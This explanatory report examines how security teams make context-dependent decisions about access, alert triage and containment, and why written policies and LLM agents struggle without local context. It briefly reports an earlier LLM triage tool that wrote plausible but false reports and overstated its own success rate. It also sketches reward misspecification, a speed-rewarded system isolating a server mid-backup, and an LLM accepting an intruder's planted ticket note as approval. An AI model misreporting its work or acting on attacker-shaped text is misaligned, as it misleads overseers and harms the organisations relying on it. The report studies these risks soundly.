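# Context-dependent judgement in security decisions and the limits of automating them with AI

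## Security decisions and the people who make them

Security decisions are the choices an organisation makes about who may use its computer systems, which signs of an attack deserve attention, and how to respond when an attack seems to be under way. Many follow from a policy, a written rule that allows, requires or forbids certain actions. Others depend on context, meaning facts and priorities outside the request or warning that change the right decision. People who know the organisation well have usually made these decisions. Software now makes some decisions of both kinds, but it remains unsettled which ones an organisation can hand over and what evidence would justify doing so.

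*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes an ordinary case that illustrates much of the difficulty of automating security decisions. A security manager, identified only as M6, worked with a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text that can read instructions and evidence and write a decision with reasons. The model kept flagging large encrypted data transfers at night, which M6 said "ticked all the boxes for an exfiltration alert" (exfiltration is the theft of data by copying it out of a network). The transfers were the organisation's scheduled backups. The model had no information about the schedule and could not have learned it from the traffic.

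### Three decisions

Access authorisation is the decision about whether a person or program may use a system or file. Usually the system's owner or the applicant's manager approves a request, an IT team sets up the permission, and software enforces it at every login. The approver sees a name, a job, the thing requested and perhaps a sentence of justification. Enforcement takes a fraction of a second, but approval can take hours or days unless somebody needs the access to deal with an emergency. In the backup case, somebody decided long before the alert to let a backup program read everything on a server and send copies elsewhere, which a thief would also want to do. The record of that approval is good evidence that the transfer is legitimate, provided someone can find it at night.

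Alert triage comes later, when something has already happened. An alert is a notice that security software produces when activity matches a pattern that may indicate an attack. Triage is the first look at the alert, in which an analyst either closes it or escalates it to someone with more expertise or authority. The analyst usually has only minutes to decide, based on the alert and whatever the organisation's logs and lookup tools return.

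Threat response begins when an attack looks real enough to act on. The most urgent part is containment, which means stopping an attack from spreading, for example by isolating a computer or disabling an account. Senior analysts and incident responders make these decisions, often with whoever owns the affected system, and how long they have depends on the attacker. In *SherAgent*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) examined 596 alerts from the security team of a large internet company and found that most of the attacks behind them were over within four hours, though a few lasted more than a day and the longest about a month. A responder who waits for certainty may therefore act too late, but acting early may cut off a healthy server in the middle of a backup. M6 warned that isolating a critical server by mistake interrupts the business that the security team exists to protect.

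### From detection rule to verdict

In larger organisations the second and third decisions belong mostly to a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems, investigates alerts and responds to attacks. The team works from logs, which record logins, network connections, file changes and running programs. A central system known as a SIEM (security information and event management) collects the logs and compares them with detection rules. Habibzadeh, Feizi and Ebrahimi Atani (2025), in *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers*, distinguish signature detection, which looks for the marks of a known attack, from anomaly detection, which models normal behaviour and reports departures from it. A backup could trigger either kind, because a rule may specify only a transfer's size, hour and outside destination, and a model of office-hours traffic will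 flag a huge transfer at two in the morning.

Security systems record too many events for people to examine them all. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites practitioner reports that a large company's SIEM takes in tens to hundreds of billions of events a day and runs hundreds or thousands of detection rules over them. At the internet company that Li and colleagues studied, hundreds of high-priority alerts a day still needed manual investigation after software had filtered the stream and removed duplicates.

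What an analyst has to work with in the backup case might look like this. The wording is illustrative and follows M6's description.

| Source | Content |
|---|---|
| Alert | High severity, possible data theft. Since 02:00 the server FILES-04 has sent 180 gigabytes of encrypted data to an outside storage address. |
| Policy | Nobody may send company data to an outside service without approval. The SOC must examine every large transfer outside working hours. |
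| Playbook | Identify the computer and the account. Check the outside address. If no legitimate purpose turns up, isolate the computer and escalate. |
| Outside fact | The storage team copies FILES-04 to that address every night at 02:00, under an approval from last year. |

A playbook is a written list of steps for handling one type of security incident. Here the playbook and the policy are both sound, but an analyst can follow them to the letter without learning whether the transfer is a theft. The answer depends on whether the transfer was approved (the policy's test) and whether it had a legitimate purpose (the playbook's test), and somebody has to find out both.

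*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes how analysts find such facts, based on fourteen months of fieldwork in the SOC of a large university, where two of the researchers worked shifts as analysts. A typical investigation there was a chain of lookups, each depending on the last. The analyst checked the outside address against reputation services, searched the SIEM for the internal machine that had contacted it, used the network's address records to match that machine's temporary address to a named device, and then looked up the device's owner. Analysts spent much of a shift copying values from one browser tab to another, and only a small fraction of the time on the judgement at the end.

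The same chain, run on the backup, would return a storage company with a clean reputation, the name of a file server and the team that looks after it. These results suggest that the transfer is legitimate, but a thief can rent space from the same company. An analyst can clear the transfer only if it matches the backup schedule in server, account and destination, and roughly in time and size. Knowing only that the organisation makes backups at night is not enough to close the alert safely.

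Two errors are possible. Treating the backup as a theft is a false positive, a harmless event treated as an attack. If an intruder copies the same server to their own address one night, and an analyst who has closed the backup alert a hundred times closes this one too, that is a false negative, an attack treated as harmless. Ndichu and colleagues also count a third outcome, an alert on which nobody reaches a decision. An unopened alert about a real theft harms the organisation as much as a mistaken closure, although no analyst has misjudged it.

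### Who may do what

A SOC protects systems it does not own, as the training organisation SANS points out, so it has to be given the authority to act on them. *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a guide from the American not-for-profit research company MITRE, recommends a charter, signed by the organisation's executives, that sets out the SOC's function, scope and authority. It also warns that no two SOCs are organised in exactly the same way, so a general account of who does what may not fit every SOC.

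Most accounts divide analysts into tiers. Tier 1 analysts do triage and are often new to the work; at the university, most were students working ten to twenty hours a week. *Ask Me Anything* (Filar, Seymour and Park, 2017), a small and now old study from a security vendor, found that Tier 1 analysts typically had "little to no authority" to act against a suspected attack. They opened a case and passed it to a higher tier. But even a junior analyst who can't disconnect a server can close an alert, which usually ends the inquiry. A more experienced colleague can correct a false positive that Tier 1 escalates, but may never see a real attack that Tier 1 dismisses.

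Descriptions of the tiers above that level differ. In *SAIBERSOC* (2020), which proposes testing SOC performance with simulated attacks, Tier 2 works out the containment and recovery strategy, and Tier 3 steps in with tailored responses when the threat reaches business-critical operations. Habibzadeh and colleagues similarly describe Tier 2 as investigating serious incidents in depth and fixing them, but they reserve Tier 3 for major incidents and threat hunting, the search for intruders that no alert has revealed. They count the SOC's manager as a fourth tier. Filar and colleagues found no distinct Tier 2 among the prominent roles in the teams they studied. Tier 3 analysts in those teams investigated escalated alerts and fixed the problems themselves, while incident responders drew up response plans but generally depended on the network's owner to decide whether to carry them out.

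Authority to investigate generally rises with expertise, but authority to disrupt something the business depends on tends to stay partly outside the SOC. In the backup example, a Tier 1 analyst might close the alert if they find the schedule and open a case if they don't. A Tier 2 analyst would then telephone the storage team and, if nobody answered, have to choose between letting a possible theft continue and isolating a server that the whole company may need at nine o'clock. In its guide, MITRE advises organisations to write escalation paths and response steps into playbooks, but also to leave staff free to act on intuition and experience.

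Time limits how much context an analyst can gather. In *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019), SOC operators put the time per case at about ten minutes at Tier 1 and up to two hours at Tier 2, with no fixed limit at Tier 3. Li and colleagues give ten to twenty minutes for a high-severity alert. The university analysts' estimates ranged from eight minutes for a routine ticket to an hour for an unfamiliar one. These figures are approximate. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of LLM adoption in SOCs, notes that there is no standard method for measuring an analyst's effort, and that industry figures mostly record elapsed time, including the hours a case spends waiting. Still, the estimates for routine triage are of the same order of magnitude. In ten minutes, an analyst can run a chain of database lookups but can seldom get a reply from a storage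 administrator at night.

### Three kinds of automation

Fixed rules are the oldest kind of automation. A person writes a condition and an action, and the software applies them identically every time. Detection signatures work this way, and so do SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) platforms, which carry out the steps of a playbook without waiting for an analyst. Someone tired of the backup alert can write an exception that closes it whenever FILES-04 sends data to the backup provider's address between two and four in the morning. The exception works because the person who wrote it knew that the transfer was a backup. It will fail when the storage team changes provider, and it will also close alerts for any theft that fits the condition.

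A trained classifier derives its own condition from past cases. Engineers describe each old alert as a list of numbers, such as size, hour, type of destination and severity, and attach the label that analysts gave it. Training then produces a function that sorts new alerts. Ndichu and colleagues write the simplest version as f: ℝᵈ → {pass, suppress}, where d is the number of features describing an alert and the output determines whether an analyst sees it. If the training data include a year of nightly transfers that analysts closed as harmless, the classifier will probably suppress the next one without anyone having written an exception. It has learned a pattern in old verdicts that doesn't include the schedule or approval behind the transfers, so it may perform badly when the routine changes. It also reproduces any mistakes the analysts made.

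LLM agents are the newest kind. An AI agent is a system that uses tools and takes several steps towards a goal, and those discussed here are usually built on an LLM. The agent Banstola and colleagues built for the university reads a ticket, works out what information is missing, calls a lookup tool, reads the result, and repeats this until it can draft a report with a verdict and a recommendation. Its tools can only read data, so a failed run wastes time but changes nothing, and an analyst signs the final report. Other organisations have gone further. One chief security officer told Thurner and colleagues that a company of more than 150,000 employees already had an LLM application triaging "impossible traveller" alerts, which appear when one account logs in from two distant places within an implausibly short time.

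Many SOCs combine these methods. A rule can raise the alert, a classifier can determine whether it reaches the queue, an agent can collect the evidence and a person can give the verdict. Each method needs the backup schedule in a different form. A rule's author has to know it in advance, and a classifier needs enough past examples that reflect it. An agent has the advantage of being able to look it up during the investigation, provided the schedule is written down and one of the agent's tools can reach it.

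Often neither condition holds. At the university, the agent marked 40 of 108 alerts as uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of those as benign. Fifteen of the 26 came from a single detection rule for Cloudflare tunnels, which make a program on a private computer reachable from the internet. A new tunnel would be alarming on many corporate networks but is ordinary on a campus where students run their own devices. The researchers write that this fact "lives in the analyst's head". The agent had gathered its evidence competently but, much like M6's model, lacked the fact that settled the matter.

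The agent that Li and colleagues deployed at the internet company has processed 53,849 alerts and takes under four minutes per investigation. Its accuracy is harder to establish than its speed. The company's earlier LLM tool reported a high success rate for its own investigations, but a manual audit found a rate of only 64.7 per cent, mainly because the tool had written plausible reports that were factually wrong. Li and colleagues report a success rate above 96 per cent for the new agent, based on 980 spot-checked cases. That is much better evidence than a tool's own tally, but it comes from the system's developers and measures whether the agent traced an attack correctly, not whether an organisation should then disconnect the server.

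## Why written policies cannot settle every case

When an analyst or a model gets the backup alert wrong, the natural response is to add the missing fact to the policy, perhaps by listing every approved transfer in the company. Lawyers, economists and philosophers have long studied the limits of this approach, mostly without computers in mind. They give different reasons why written instructions cannot cover every case, and each reason calls for a different remedy.

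### Words and unforeseen cases

The best-known argument comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who imagined a rule forbidding vehicles in a public park in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958). The rule plainly covers cars, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart concluded that a general word has a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra of debatable cases". In those cases nobody can deduce the answer from the rule, so someone has to take responsibility for a decision.

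In the backup example, the ban on unapproved transfers to an outside service also has a core and a penumbra. An employee who uploads the customer database to a personal account clearly breaks it. It is harder to say whether a cloud account that the company rents is an "outside service", or whether last year's approval still holds after the storage provider moves the copies to another country.

Better definitions would help, but Hart thought they could not settle every case. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he called the problem open texture and pointed out that definitions also consist of general words. He then gave a deeper reason that does not depend on language. Rule-makers cannot foresee every combination of circumstances, so they cannot have settled all of their own aims. People who ban vehicles to keep a park quiet have decided that quiet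 matters more than motorists' convenience. They have not decided whether it matters more than a child's fun until a child arrives with an electric toy car. A stricter definition of "vehicle" would settle that question in advance, but "in the dark", before the rule-makers knew which cases would arise.

Thornton's *Closing In on Open Texture* asks whether law has an open texture beyond that of the language it is written in. Hart's argument about aims suggests that security policies do. A company could remove all doubt about the words "outside service" by defining them with an exact list of network addresses, but it would still not have decided whether staff may send an emergency copy to an address missing from the list.

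In his reply to Hart, the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller attacked Hart's account of the easy cases and objected to treating interpretation as a search for the meaning of single words. *Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) discusses his counterexample, a truck in perfect working order used as a memorial in the park. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but Fuller argued that nobody can tell whether the rule covers it without asking what the rule is for. A comparable security case might arise while ransomware, malicious software that encrypts files to extort payment, is spreading through a network. A storage administrator copies the remaining files to an unapproved outside service to save them. The wording of the policy forbids the copy, but its purpose arguably favours it. Such cases are hard to automate because nothing in the wording marks them as doubtful, so software that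 refers a case to a person only when a term is unclear would block the copy.

Hart thought that rules work smoothly in the great mass of ordinary cases, and neither argument shows that most cases are hard. He thought rules work best in two kinds of case. In the first, one feature, such as the killing of a person, nearly always outweighs everything else about the situation. In the second, such as deciding which side of the road to drive on, people need a fixed rule more than they need any particular one. Security has many cases of both kinds. A ban on sharing passwords has few exceptions worth allowing, and a naming scheme for servers only has to be uniform. Large transfers are less suited to a fixed rule because their size is weak evidence of their purpose.

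Open texture explains why some security decisions are hard, but it does not explain the difficulty with the nightly backup. The policy plainly allowed the backup, and the decision was hard because the analyst could not see the approval.

Hart also considered teaching rules by example rather than in words. A father takes off his hat in church and tells his son to do the same. The boy must work out whether it matters which hand he uses, how fast he moves or where he puts the hat, and he manages because he knows roughly what adults care about in church. A classifier trained on closed alerts must also infer the rule from examples, but without that knowledge. A year of closed alerts about backups from one server to one address at 02:00 fits "close transfers from this server", "close transfers to this address" and "close transfers at this hour" equally well.

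### When it pays to decide in advance

Even if policy-makers could foresee a case, writing a rule for it might not be worth their time. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, because lawmakers choose the number before anyone drives. A ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard, because a court decides afterwards what was unreasonable. Rules generally take more work to make, because somebody has to investigate in advance, but they save drivers and courts from having to work out what a standard requires each time.

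A simplified calculation shows how the number of cases affects the choice. Let F be the extra cost of writing a rule instead of a standard, s the cost of applying the standard to one case, r the cost of applying the rule to one case, and n the number of cases. The rule is cheaper when

n(s − r) > F.

If an engineer spends six hours researching, writing and testing an exception for the nightly backup, and the exception saves an analyst ten minutes per alert, it saves as much time as it took after 36 alerts, or a little over five weeks. Detailed rules for the data transfers in a one-time merger would probably take longer to write than they would save. This calculation leaves out the harm from wrong decisions. If an exception hides one real theft, the loss may be far greater than the value of the time saved.

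Kaplow also separates when a decision is made from how detailed it is. Contrary to what people often think, a rule can be more sensitive to circumstances than a standard, because a rule can have dozens of conditions and an official can apply a standard by looking at two or three facts. If a policy keeps blocking legitimate transfers, the organisation may therefore need a more detailed rule, not more discretion for its analysts.

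The choice between a rule and a standard can also change over time. Hart observed that when later courts treat decisions about a standard as precedents, those decisions function much like new rules. A SOC's closed tickets can have the same effect. Analysts may need to think hard about the first few transfers to a new storage provider, but after the tenth similar closure someone can write down what they have learned.

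### Gaps in contracts

Economists who study contracts have found similar limits. Two parties may leave a contract incomplete because they cannot foresee an event, because it is too unlikely to be worth drafting a clause for, or because a court could not verify the facts the clause would depend on. In 1986 Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued that what matters then is who holds the residual rights of control, meaning the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. In their theory, the asset's owner holds these rights. Authority over containment often works similarly. If a SOC's charter lets analysts isolate laptops but does not mention production servers, the decision about a server usually falls to its owner.

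Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield applied the theory to AI in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019). They compare a contract to a reward function, the numerical score that designers train an AI system to maximise. In one example, a robot earns rewards for carrying boxes across a room with a vase in its path. The reward function does not mention the vase, so the robot knocks it over. A human worker would walk around the vase even though the employment contract doesn't mention it, because people understand that custom and law add many unstated terms to a job. The researchers conclude that better rewards are not enough and that designers also need systems that can fill gaps as a member of the community would.

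A security system could fail in the same way as the robot. If designers rewarded a response system only for stopping attacks quickly, it might isolate FILES-04 in the middle of a backup and still score well. The comparison between contracts and AI systems is a conceptual argument, not an experiment, and it fits some cases better than others. Much of contract theory concerns people who exploit a gap for their own benefit, whereas a badly specified system can do damage with nothing to gain. Gaps can also be filled by shared norms only where such norms exist. Nearly everyone agrees that a worker should not break a vase to save two seconds, but no general custom settles whether a company should lose a morning's sales to reduce the risk of losing its customer records.

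### Knowledge that stays unwritten

A written policy can include only knowledge that someone can put into words. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". People can recognise a familiar face in a crowd, for instance, without being able to say how. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), he described how cyclists keep their balance by steering along a series of curves. For a given lean, the sharpness of each curve is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Few cyclists know this formula, and learning it would not keep a beginner upright.

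Polanyi explained such skills by saying that people rely on some details while attending to something else. Someone feeling their way with a stick relies on the pressure on their palm while attending to the ground at the stick's tip. An experienced analyst may likewise notice that a login looks wrong without being able to list the features that make it look that way. If so, any rule the analyst writes will leave out some of what they know.

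This argument explains the limits of written instructions well, but it is much weaker when applied to machines. Nobody wrote down how people recognise faces, yet face-recognition software works because it learned from examples. A model could in principle learn an analyst's sense of a suspicious login in the same way. This would require training data that contain enough examples and record the features the analyst was responding to.

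Much of what SOC staff leave unwritten is also easier to put into words than how to balance or recognise a face. Okada, Oba and Yanai (2026), in *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!*, interviewed fifteen practitioners from eight organisations about what makes a good report on an alert. Most of the organisations had no formal document listing their criteria, but several veterans used similar ones. The researchers drew eleven criteria from interviews of thirty to sixty minutes and combined them with published guidance to make a checklist. The fifteenth interview added nothing new, which suggests that they had learned most of what this group could tell them.

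People still needed judgement to apply the checklist. Two people with more than seven years of SOC-related experience applied it independently to ten real reports. For more than 60 per cent of the items, they agreed on whether the reports met the requirement, but they disagreed on the rest. The written criteria put private knowledge into general terms, and it is not always clear whether a general term applies to a particular case.

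The interviews also showed that report-writers cannot always supply full context. One practitioner said that without knowing what a machine is for, or whether its traffic is business-related, "we often cannot clearly determine whether an alert is a false positive". Okada and colleagues considered it unrealistic to expect a SOC to have complete and current knowledge of every environment it monitors, so their checklist covers whether analysts gathered and used enough context.

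### The same transfer in different settings

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, developed a theory called contextual integrity to explain why people accept some disclosures and object to others. She set it out in a 2004 article and in her book *Privacy in Context* (2010). A patient expects a doctor to share details of an illness with a specialist, but would object if the doctor sent the same details to the patient's employer. A label such as "confidential" cannot distinguish the two disclosures, because the information is the same in both.

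Nissenbaum describes a flow of information by five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information and the transmission principle. The transmission principle is the condition under which the information moves, such as confidentiality or the subject's consent. A flow is proper when all five parameters fit the norms of the setting. If FILES-04 holds personnel records, the backup and a theft might compare as follows.

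| Parameter | Nightly backup | Theft |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The storage team's backup program | An intruder using the same program |
| Recipient | The company's account with a storage provider | The intruder's account with the same provider |
| Subject | The company's employees | The company's employees |
| Type of information | Personnel records | Personnel records |
| Transmission principle | Approved, and for recovery only | No approval |

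Both columns could produce almost the same alert, so an analyst would have to find the differences elsewhere.

The theory is useful as a list of what to find out, but it works less well when a setting has no settled norms. Suppose a SOC wants to send its logs, which include employees' names and browsing records, to an outside company that runs an LLM. Nissenbaum would compare the new practice with established ones, then ask how it affects the people involved and the purposes of the setting. This helps a decision-maker reason about the case, but reasonable people may still weigh the answers differently. The theory also concerns information flows, so it is little help in deciding whether to disconnect a server.

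### Two formal limits

Two theorems about computer security might seem to prove that software needs human judgement. They are important results, but neither proves that.

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, asked which policies a run-time monitor can enforce. Such a monitor watches a program step by step and stops it when the next step would violate the policy. Firewalls and the access controls in operating systems generally work this way. The monitor sees only the current run of the program, and only up to the present moment. Write σ for a run and P(σ) for the statement that σ complies with the policy. Schneider showed that a monitor can enforce the policy only if it meets three conditions:

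- **Runs count separately.** The program complies if P(σ) is true for every run σ, without any comparison between runs.
- **Violations are permanent.** If P is false for the start of a run, it is false for every continuation of that run.
- **Violations appear in finite time.** If P(σ) is false, then P is already false for the first i steps of σ, for some finite i.

Computer scientists call policies that meet these conditions safety properties. One of Schneider's examples forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states to enforce this policy. It starts in "no file read", where it allows everything, and moves to "file read" when the program reads a file. After that, it stops the program if the program tries to send anything.

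Access control is a safety property because a single forbidden operation violates it. A ban on information flow, which prevents people from inferring a secret from what they can observe, is not a safety property. Whether an output reveals a secret depends partly on what the output would have been if the secret had been different, and a monitor can observe only the run that happened. A guarantee that nobody will wait forever for a resource is not a safety property either, because someone still waiting at any given moment might get access later.

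A policy must meet Schneider's conditions for a monitor to enforce it, but meeting them is not always sufficient. For example, a rule that nobody waits more than ten seconds is a safety property, but a monitor can't enforce it by stopping the program, because time keeps passing. Basin et al. (2012) later refined Schneider's setting by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

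The theorem applies to monitors that watch a program's steps as it runs and can only stop it. It does not cover tools that analyse a program before it runs, and monitors that can insert or suppress actions can enforce some further policies. A person who could only watch the same steps and stop the program would face the same limits. Organisations can also enforce a stricter policy than the one they want. For example, blocking every outside transfer prevents theft by that route but also stops the backup.

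Schneider notes informally that somebody has to check that the formal policy matches what people meant. For example, a ban on sending messages works only if the definition of "send" includes every way the system can send one, and some of these may be hard to find.

In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) asked whether an algorithm can predict where a right might spread after somebody grants it. They modelled access as a table with a row for each subject (a user or program), a column for each object (such as a file) and a set of rights in each cell. Commands can change the table by adding or removing rights, or by creating or destroying subjects and objects. For example, a command might check that Sam owns a file and then give Joe the right to read it. A table is safe for a given right if no sequence of commands can put that right into a cell that lacked it.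 This meaning of "safe" differs from Schneider's.

Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can determine for every access system whether a right will leak. Their proof uses an access table to imitate a Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each subject represents one cell of the tape, and ownership links put the cells in order. Rights represent the symbols and the machine's current state, and commands carry out its moves. A certain right then appears in the table if and only if the machine reaches its final state. No algorithm can determine for every Turing machine whether this will happen, so none can predict leaks for every access system.

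The result leaves room for useful analysis, as the paper stresses. Engineers can still prove that a particular system is safe, and algorithms exist for some restricted classes of system. One such class allows only a single basic operation per command, though Harrison and colleagues thought it unrealistic. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found an error in the proof of how hard safety is to decide for this class. If commands cannot create new subjects or objects, an algorithm can always determine whether the system is safe, but it may take impractically long.

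Human administrators have no general method that gets around the theorem either. An owner can always pass on rights to a file, so almost every table would count as unsafe if the test included the owner. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest removing the owner and any other subjects whom the owner trusts not to pass the right on. The table does not record whether a colleague deserves that trust, so people have to supply that judgement before the test is useful.

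### Four kinds of missing context

These arguments describe different kinds of gaps, and organisations need to know which kind they are facing. The four kinds below are this report's own classification, and a single case may involve more than one.

| What is missing | Security example | Cure |
|---|---|---|
| Facts held in an unconnected system | The backup schedule is in the storage team's calendar, which the SOC's tools cannot read. | Integration: connect the calendar to the tools. |
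| Knowledge nobody recorded | Analysts at a university know that students often run network tunnels, but no document mentions it. | Elicitation: ask the analysts and write down what they know. |
| Priorities nobody has decided | The company has never decided whether a probable theft justifies shutting down its ordering system. | A decision by someone with authority over both risks. |
| Evidence an attacker can shape | An intruder names a copying job "nightly backup" and writes in the ticket that the storage team approved it. | Independent verification: confirm the approval with a source the intruder cannot alter. |

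Unconnected facts are the simplest to deal with because someone has already recorded the answer. Connecting them is mostly technical work, although a connected calendar is reliable only if the storage team keeps it updated. Unrecorded knowledge takes more effort because someone has to know whom to ask and what to ask about. The answers also go out of date, and triage standards change.

An organisation can mistake priorities it has not decided for knowledge it has not written down. If a manager asks five experienced analysts whether to isolate the ordering system and they all give the same answer for the same reason, the organisation probably has an unwritten practice. But if their answers differ because they weigh lost sales and stolen data differently, there may be no shared practice to record, and somebody responsible for both the sales and the data has to choose. This is Hart's point about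 aims, applied to security. Disputes over vague wording can also come from undecided priorities. When everyone knows the facts and the policy's purpose but still disagrees about whether "outside service" covers a case, they are disagreeing about what the company's priorities should be.

Evidence shaped by an attacker differs from the other cases because the information is present and may look complete. Collecting more of it does not necessarily help, since ten records that agree are weak evidence if one intruder could have changed them all. To confirm the backup, an analyst should call the storage team on a number from the staff directory rather than the ticket, though this helps only if the intruder has not altered the directory.

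### What language models change

One objection is that most of these arguments concern rules, and LLMs do not need detailed rules. An organisation can instruct a model to close alerts about transfers with a legitimate business purpose, and the model can apply that standard to an approval written in ordinary prose. It can also consider a policy's purpose, as Fuller wanted. AI therefore does not necessarily share the limits of written rules.

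This objection is largely right about open texture, and some evidence supports it. Okada and colleagues used their checklist to guide an LLM in rating reports on vague qualities, such as whether the analyst explained the business impact clearly, and its ratings matched those of veteran practitioners better than existing LLM methods did. They were testing their own system, and they looked at the quality of reports, not decisions about attacks. Still, the result suggests that a model can apply criteria that would be very hard to turn into fixed rules.

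If an LLM lowers the cost of applying a standard to each case (s in Kaplow's comparison), a rule has to cover more cases before it is worth writing. However, staff may find it harder to predict what the model will allow under a standard than what a rule allows.

Applying a vague standard to known facts is a different problem from finding missing context. Of the four kinds, LLMs help most with unrecorded knowledge, and only with the part that is common across organisations. A model's training data may include the fact that companies often run backups at night, even if nobody at this company has written that down, but it will not include an unrecorded arrangement between two local teams. A model can also make unconnected facts easier to integrate because it can read untidy calendars and emails, but somebody still has to give it access.

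If a company has not decided whether avoiding lost sales matters more than preventing data theft, an LLM cannot settle the question by interpreting the policy well. It can set out the options or predict what the managers would probably choose, and managers can authorise it to act on that prediction. Without that authorisation, the model's choice is a guess about a decision the company has not made. Skill with language also does not make evidence trustworthy when an attacker has shaped it. An LLM may read an intruder's note in a ticket and accept it as proof of approval, whereas a fixed rule that checks only a server and an address will ignore the note.

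## How much discretion procedures leave, and how people use it

Discretion is the room a policy or playbook leaves for the person applying it to choose among outcomes. An analyst can use it to close the backup alert correctly because they know the storage team's schedule, or to close the alert unread at the end of a long shift. How much discretion an organisation should leave its staff depends on how much its procedures already leave and how well staff use it.

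### Granted, interpretive and taken

Some procedures grant discretion openly, such as a playbook that lets an analyst isolate a laptop "if appropriate". Others leave discretion because their wording needs interpreting. If a policy requires staff to escalate every serious incident, someone still has to decide which incidents are serious. People also take discretion that a policy denies them, as when an employee lends a colleague a password because an access request has stalled.

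An organisation can reduce granted discretion by editing the text of a procedure, but it can only partly reduce interpretive discretion, for the reasons Hart gave. Tighter wording may even increase the discretion people take, if it makes their jobs harder.

In *The Model of Rules* (1967), the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin compared discretion to the hole in a doughnut, which exists only because of the ring around it. A sergeant ordered to take his five most experienced men on patrol has what Dworkin called weak discretion, because the order sets a standard that takes judgement to apply. A sergeant ordered to pick any five men has strong discretion, because the order sets no standard for the choice, though people can still criticise him for choosing stupidly or out of spite. Dworkin also used "weak discretion" for the authority to make a final decision, such as an umpire's.

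The distinction affects whether a disagreement implies a mistake. Two analysts who may each pick any ten old alerts to re-examine can choose differently without either being wrong. But if they must escalate real attacks and they disagree about an alert, at least one of them has made a mistake. Triage decisions are mostly of the second kind, and a Tier 1 analyst's decision to close an alert is often also final.

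### Where the procedures stop

Many organisations use guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) when they write their own procedures. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) replaced NIST's 2012 handbook on handling incidents. Nelson and colleagues explain that the details of incident response now change too often, and vary too much between organisations, for one static document to hold. They call it "impossible to have detailed procedures for every possible situation" and advise organisations to write procedures for the most common incidents and for a few urgent tasks, such as rebuilding the main login system.

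Several phrases in the guidance leave a decision to a person.

| Decision | Wording in the NIST guidance | What someone still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Declaring an incident | "consider known false positives" | Whether this event is enough like past false alarms to discount it |
| Escalating | "escalated or elevated as needed" | When the need is great enough |
| Choosing a strategy | "balancing the need to quickly recover" against watching the attacker | How much further damage to risk for better evidence |
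| Containing an attack | "manually select and perform containment actions" | Which action to take, and on which systems |
| Shutting down a critical service | Leaders "may have decision-making authority" | Whether the decision belongs to leaders at all |

Nelson and colleagues narrow some of these choices by suggesting factors for ranking incidents, such as how critical the affected system is, what data the attack touches and how easily the organisation could recover. They do not weight the factors, so two responders could consider all of them and still reach different decisions. The "may" in the last row is sensible in guidance for organisations of every size, but a company that copied it into its own policy would leave its staff unsure who can switch off the ordering system.

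Playbooks are more specific, but they leave similar decisions to the responder. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published incident response playbooks for federal agencies in 2021. For containment, they list factors the responder has to weigh, including the effect on the agency's work, the time and resources needed, and the preservation of evidence.

In *How Ready is Your Ready?*, Stevens, Votipka and colleagues (2022) give an example playbook for password-guessing attacks from inside a network. The responder identifies the systems under attack and the likely source, then has to "isolate source and/or victim nodes". Later steps are to find the compromised accounts, fix the root cause and restore service. The words "and/or" leave the responder to decide whether to disconnect the machine under attack, which may be one the business depends on. Working out which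 machines matter most is an optional step in the playbook.

### Playbooks in use

Stevens and colleagues also tested whether staff could write and use such documents. Twelve employees of two organisations that had never used playbooks each wrote two, one on password guessing and one on the misuse of valid passwords. They used two common design methods, one based on flowcharts and the other on text from NIST's 2012 handbook, and took 33 to 42 minutes per playbook on average. Three outside experts judged 11 of the 24 playbooks too thin for real use.

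The experts often found that a playbook lacked "implied" tasks, steps that the plan needed but the writer had left out. One playbook relied on a decoy account that no real employee should use, so any login to it would raise an alert. Administrators might log in to such an account periodically to stop it expiring, but the playbook had no step for checking this, so a responder could have mistaken routine maintenance for an attack. The experts also found too much automation in four playbooks. Several disabled accounts automatically during a password-guessing attack, which could have locked out the administrators trying to stop it.

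One of the organisations then adopted the two best playbooks, and the researchers arranged three simulated attacks without warning the staff. In the first, two experienced employees noticed the attack within 12 minutes and completed their response within an hour. Both credited their experience more than the playbook, and one said looking at it "just slowed me down". A junior colleague missed the alert at least 19 times over 14 days. In the second exercise, an experienced employee finished in 65 minutes, and the researchers stopped waiting for the junior one after 11 days.

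Staff then rewrote the playbooks with exact commands, click-by-click instructions and lists of whom to inform. The organisation also encouraged junior staff to ask senior colleagues for help. In the third exercise, the same junior employee noticed the attack in three minutes and finished in 90 minutes. A second junior employee, who had joined two weeks earlier, took 104 minutes.

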